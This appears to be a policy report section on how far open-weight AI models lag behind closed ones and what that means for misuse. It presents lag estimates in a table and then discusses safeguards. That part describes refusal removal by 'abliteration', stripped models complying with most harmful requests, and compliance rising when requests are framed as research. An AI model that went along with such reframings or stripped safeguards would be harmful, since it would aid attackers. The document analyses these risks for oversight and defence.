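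Some of these changes happened more because the models changed than because the writers changed their minds. The three leading systems named in the interim report were all closed, so the dangers of open weights mattered less then than they do now.

### Why the capability lag matters

The capability lag is the time the best open-weight models take to match the best closed ones. During the lag, a new ability is available only on company servers, behind filters and user accounts. This gives software makers, banks and hospitals time to learn what the ability does and prepare. Once an open-weight model catches up, anyone with enough computing power can use it without those controls.

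If defenders need P months to prepare for an ability and the lag is L months, the period in which they are exposed is:

exposure = P − L, or zero if L is longer than P

Suppose a hospital group needs nine months to replace software that a new model can break into. If open-weight models lag by six months, the group is exposed for three months, and if the lag shrinks to four months, it is exposed for five. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) warned in July 2026 that a shorter lag leaves defenders less time to prepare for cyberattacks, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

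The calculation optimistically assumes that defenders start work as soon as the closed model appears. It also assumes that nobody steals the model's weights, since a theft could eliminate the lag. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to keep out the most capable attackers.

### The lag since DeepSeek R1

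In the early years of chatbots, open-weight models took a long time to catch up with closed ones. More than a year passed before an open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3 405B, matched GPT-4, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis based on a test called WeirdML. In September 2024, OpenAI previewed o1, which reasons at length before answering. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, the first really capable open-weight model of this kind. Bengio and colleagues say that R1 performed comparably to o1 on several benchmarks.

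Researchers have since measured the lag in several ways. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, published estimates in October 2025 and, with newer models, in May 2026. It used its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. AISI compared hacking abilities in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and Epoch did the same in October 2026, as listed in its *Open-weight models*. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a research agenda by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, gives a range for the lag on common benchmarks.

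| Estimate | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Various tasks | 5 to 22 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | 3 months on average |
| 2026 edition of the Report | General ability | "less than one year" in the text, "approximately one year" in a caption |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI, most of 2025 | Cyber tasks | 6 to 10 months |
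| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Singapore Consensus, July 2026 | Common benchmarks | 3 to 12 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber tasks, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

Both of the Report's phrases rely on Epoch's index. "Less than one year" is consistent with a gap of three months, though very cautious. "Approximately one year" is inconsistent with three months and looks like a loose reading of the chart above it, so the wording in the text is the better guide.

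The difference between Epoch AI's three-month and four-month figures probably means little. GLM-5.1, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 7 April 2026, scores 149.9 in Epoch's May 2026 table. GPT-5 had scored 150.0 exactly eight months earlier. Less than two weeks after GLM-5.1, Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score five months before. A difference of 1.7 points therefore changes the lag from eight months to five, and the uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6's score spans nearly 11 points.

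The scale has also changed, so the 8-point gap of 2026 is not directly comparable to the 7-point gap of 2025. In October 2025, Epoch AI described the average gap of about 7 points as similar to the gap between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. In the May 2026 table, those two models are only 2.7 points apart.

Epoch's average may also be too low. Epoch compares the 8-point gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models*, compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers cannot see, and finds that the public ones understate the lag by almost a factor of two. That correction would raise Epoch's four months to almost eight. But private testers often run open-weight models through outside companies, and if those companies serve the models badly, the tests may overstate the lag.

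A lag in months also says nothing about how far ahead the best closed model is. In yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the calculation for an open-weight model released on date D with score S is:

lag = D − T

where T is the earliest date on which any closed model scored at least S. By this measure GLM-5.2, with a score of 51 on a different index, was 3.4 months behind in June 2026, because it matched GPT-5.4. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60. Nobody can say how many months behind Claude Fable 5 the open-weight models are until one of them reaches 60.

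The estimates suggest that open-weight models lagged by about half a year in 2026, with large differences between tasks. AISI's figures show the lag shrinking for cyberattacks, but Epoch's later figure of six to seven months is at the upper end of AISI's range. Epoch's general estimates also show no further narrowing after October 2025. The gap seems to have narrowed mostly between GPT-4 and the models of 2025.

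A steady lag is not reassuring if closed models keep improving, because open-weight models gain the same abilities half a year later. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, a newsletter for people who follow the AI business, that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, but GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow. The claim about R1 is surely exaggerated, but the comparison is still useful because a model that can do a programmer's job can help a criminal more than one that only does well in tests.

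Such abilities take still longer to reach home computers. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip matched the frontier within a year. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each, far more than an ordinary computer's memory. To use it now, a criminal has to rent or own powerful hardware, or find a company willing to run it.

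### Safeguards and misuse in 2026

Moonshot began offering Kimi K3 as an online service on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. Between those dates, AISI and CAISI released their joint assessment of the model's hacking ability. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, one of their tests used 41 flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs code from websites. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but much worse than the leading American models. In a simulated 32-step attack, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

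The institutes also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from developing exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) or helping with attacks, so there was little safeguard to remove for these tasks. Tamper resistance matters only if the developer has trained the model to refuse, and some developers evidently have not done so for cyberattacks. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a similar imbalance in GLM-5.2, which was a few months behind the leading closed models in ability but much further behind in safety.

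Open-weight models do not always start out less safe than closed ones, however. In a pilot test in 2026, counter-terrorism specialists put harmful requests to 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, and graded nearly 2,500 answers. Claude, a closed model, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, were rated safest. About a third of the answers gave real help beyond what an ordinary search would find. When the specialists presented the same requests as research, the models' compliance rate rose from 17% to 42%.

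The two models in the sample whose safety training had been deliberately removed complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. Two models are too few to support a general estimate, but the result fits the earlier removal experiments. A developer can build good refusals into an open-weight model, as Falcon3 shows, but cannot ensure that they remain in the copies people use.

The specialists asked each question once and never followed up, so a persistent user would probably have got more help. But the models ranged from small to large, so their average is a poor guide to any particular model.

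Open-weight models with their refusals removed are easy to find. People have modified large models this way within days of release and posted the results on the same websites as the originals. Researchers have also suppressed refusals in Kimi K2, which has a trillion weights, by editing the weights directly, a technique known as "abliteration". The technique can make a model less capable, but the experiment partly addresses the objection that earlier work mostly used much smaller models.

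Bengio and his co-writers do not say how many such models are in circulation. *Beyond the Binary* reports that Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models in July 2025, but such a count is hard to interpret because many models on these sites are copies or compressed versions of others. The number of downloads would be more informative, but it would still exclude copies that people share privately.

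The best new evidence of what attackers can do with an open-weight model comes from an experiment that Epoch AI reported in October 2026. Software makers often publish the code of a security fix before they send the update to users, and a careful reader can use that code to find the flaw. In the experiment, GLM-5.3 turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases. Each attack cost roughly $1,000 and needed only one click from the victim.

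The researchers did this themselves, so it is not a case of criminal misuse, but it shows that half a year's warning is of limited value if published fixes give attackers what they need. Firefox's developers could shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it, which would also help against closed models.

Evidence of actual harm is harder to tie to open weights. One tally of terrorist plots and attacks lists more than 30 cases in which AI gave practical help. The cases are linked to more than 70 deaths and involved at least 11 AI tools. The tally does not show how many of those tools were open-weight models, or whether the attackers would have managed without AI. The same uncertainty affects most reports of AI-assisted fraud and hacking. The exception is AI-generated sexual images of children, which were already known to be made most often with altered open-weight generators.

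A company can search its records for customers who misuse its closed models, and several have published what they found. Nobody has such records for an open-weight model running on a private computer, so known cases of misuse will tend to understate the role of open-weight models.

### The Singapore Consensus and other later statements

No third Key Update seems to have appeared by the autumn of 2026. Bengio also co-chairs a separate United Nations scientific panel on AI, which published a preliminary report on 1 July. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel warned that the evidence on AI may become clear too late to act on. NTIA had raised the same worry about open weights in 2024.

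The Singapore Consensus deals with open-weight models in much more detail. It came out of a meeting in May 2026 and had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba and Huawei. Its main strength as evidence is this breadth, since the companies have opposing interests in open release. But Bengio was on its steering committee, and two of its lead writers, Stephen Casper and Sören Mindermann, had also worked on the second Key Update, so its agreement with the Report is weaker evidence than one would expect from the number of contributors.

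Bengio and colleagues say that powerful open-weight models have contributed to many misuse incidents, and that misuse in general has grown steeply, especially cyberattacks and fake sexual images. They call risk management for these models "fundamentally challenging" and say that researchers do not know which abilities filtering works for or how to filter well at scale.

They write that some models might enable serious misuse if released with open weights, even with safeguards. Others might hinder science or concentrate a great deal of power if kept closed, and some might be dangerous either way. They do not conclude that developers should keep all powerful models closed. Distinguishing these cases is more useful than a general verdict on openness, but they do not say how a developer can tell in advance which kind of model it has.

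The biggest change from the 2025 version of the Consensus is the new version's emphasis on societal resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. The 2025 version had three main areas of research: assessing risks, building safer systems and controlling them after deployment. The new version adds resilience as a fourth, on the grounds that prevention alone is not enough. Bengio and colleagues call resilience research "essential" for open-weight models because prevention is so difficult.

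The Consensus proposes measures including tools that help defenders find and repair software flaws faster, shared reporting of serious cyber incidents, and worldwide screening of synthetic DNA orders, which would make it harder for someone with dangerous instructions to get the materials. None of these depends on a model's safeguards staying in place, but they take time to build. The Consensus also reports that new AI models had abruptly raised the number of flaws found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. Defenders have to repair each of those flaws before an open-weight model can find it too.
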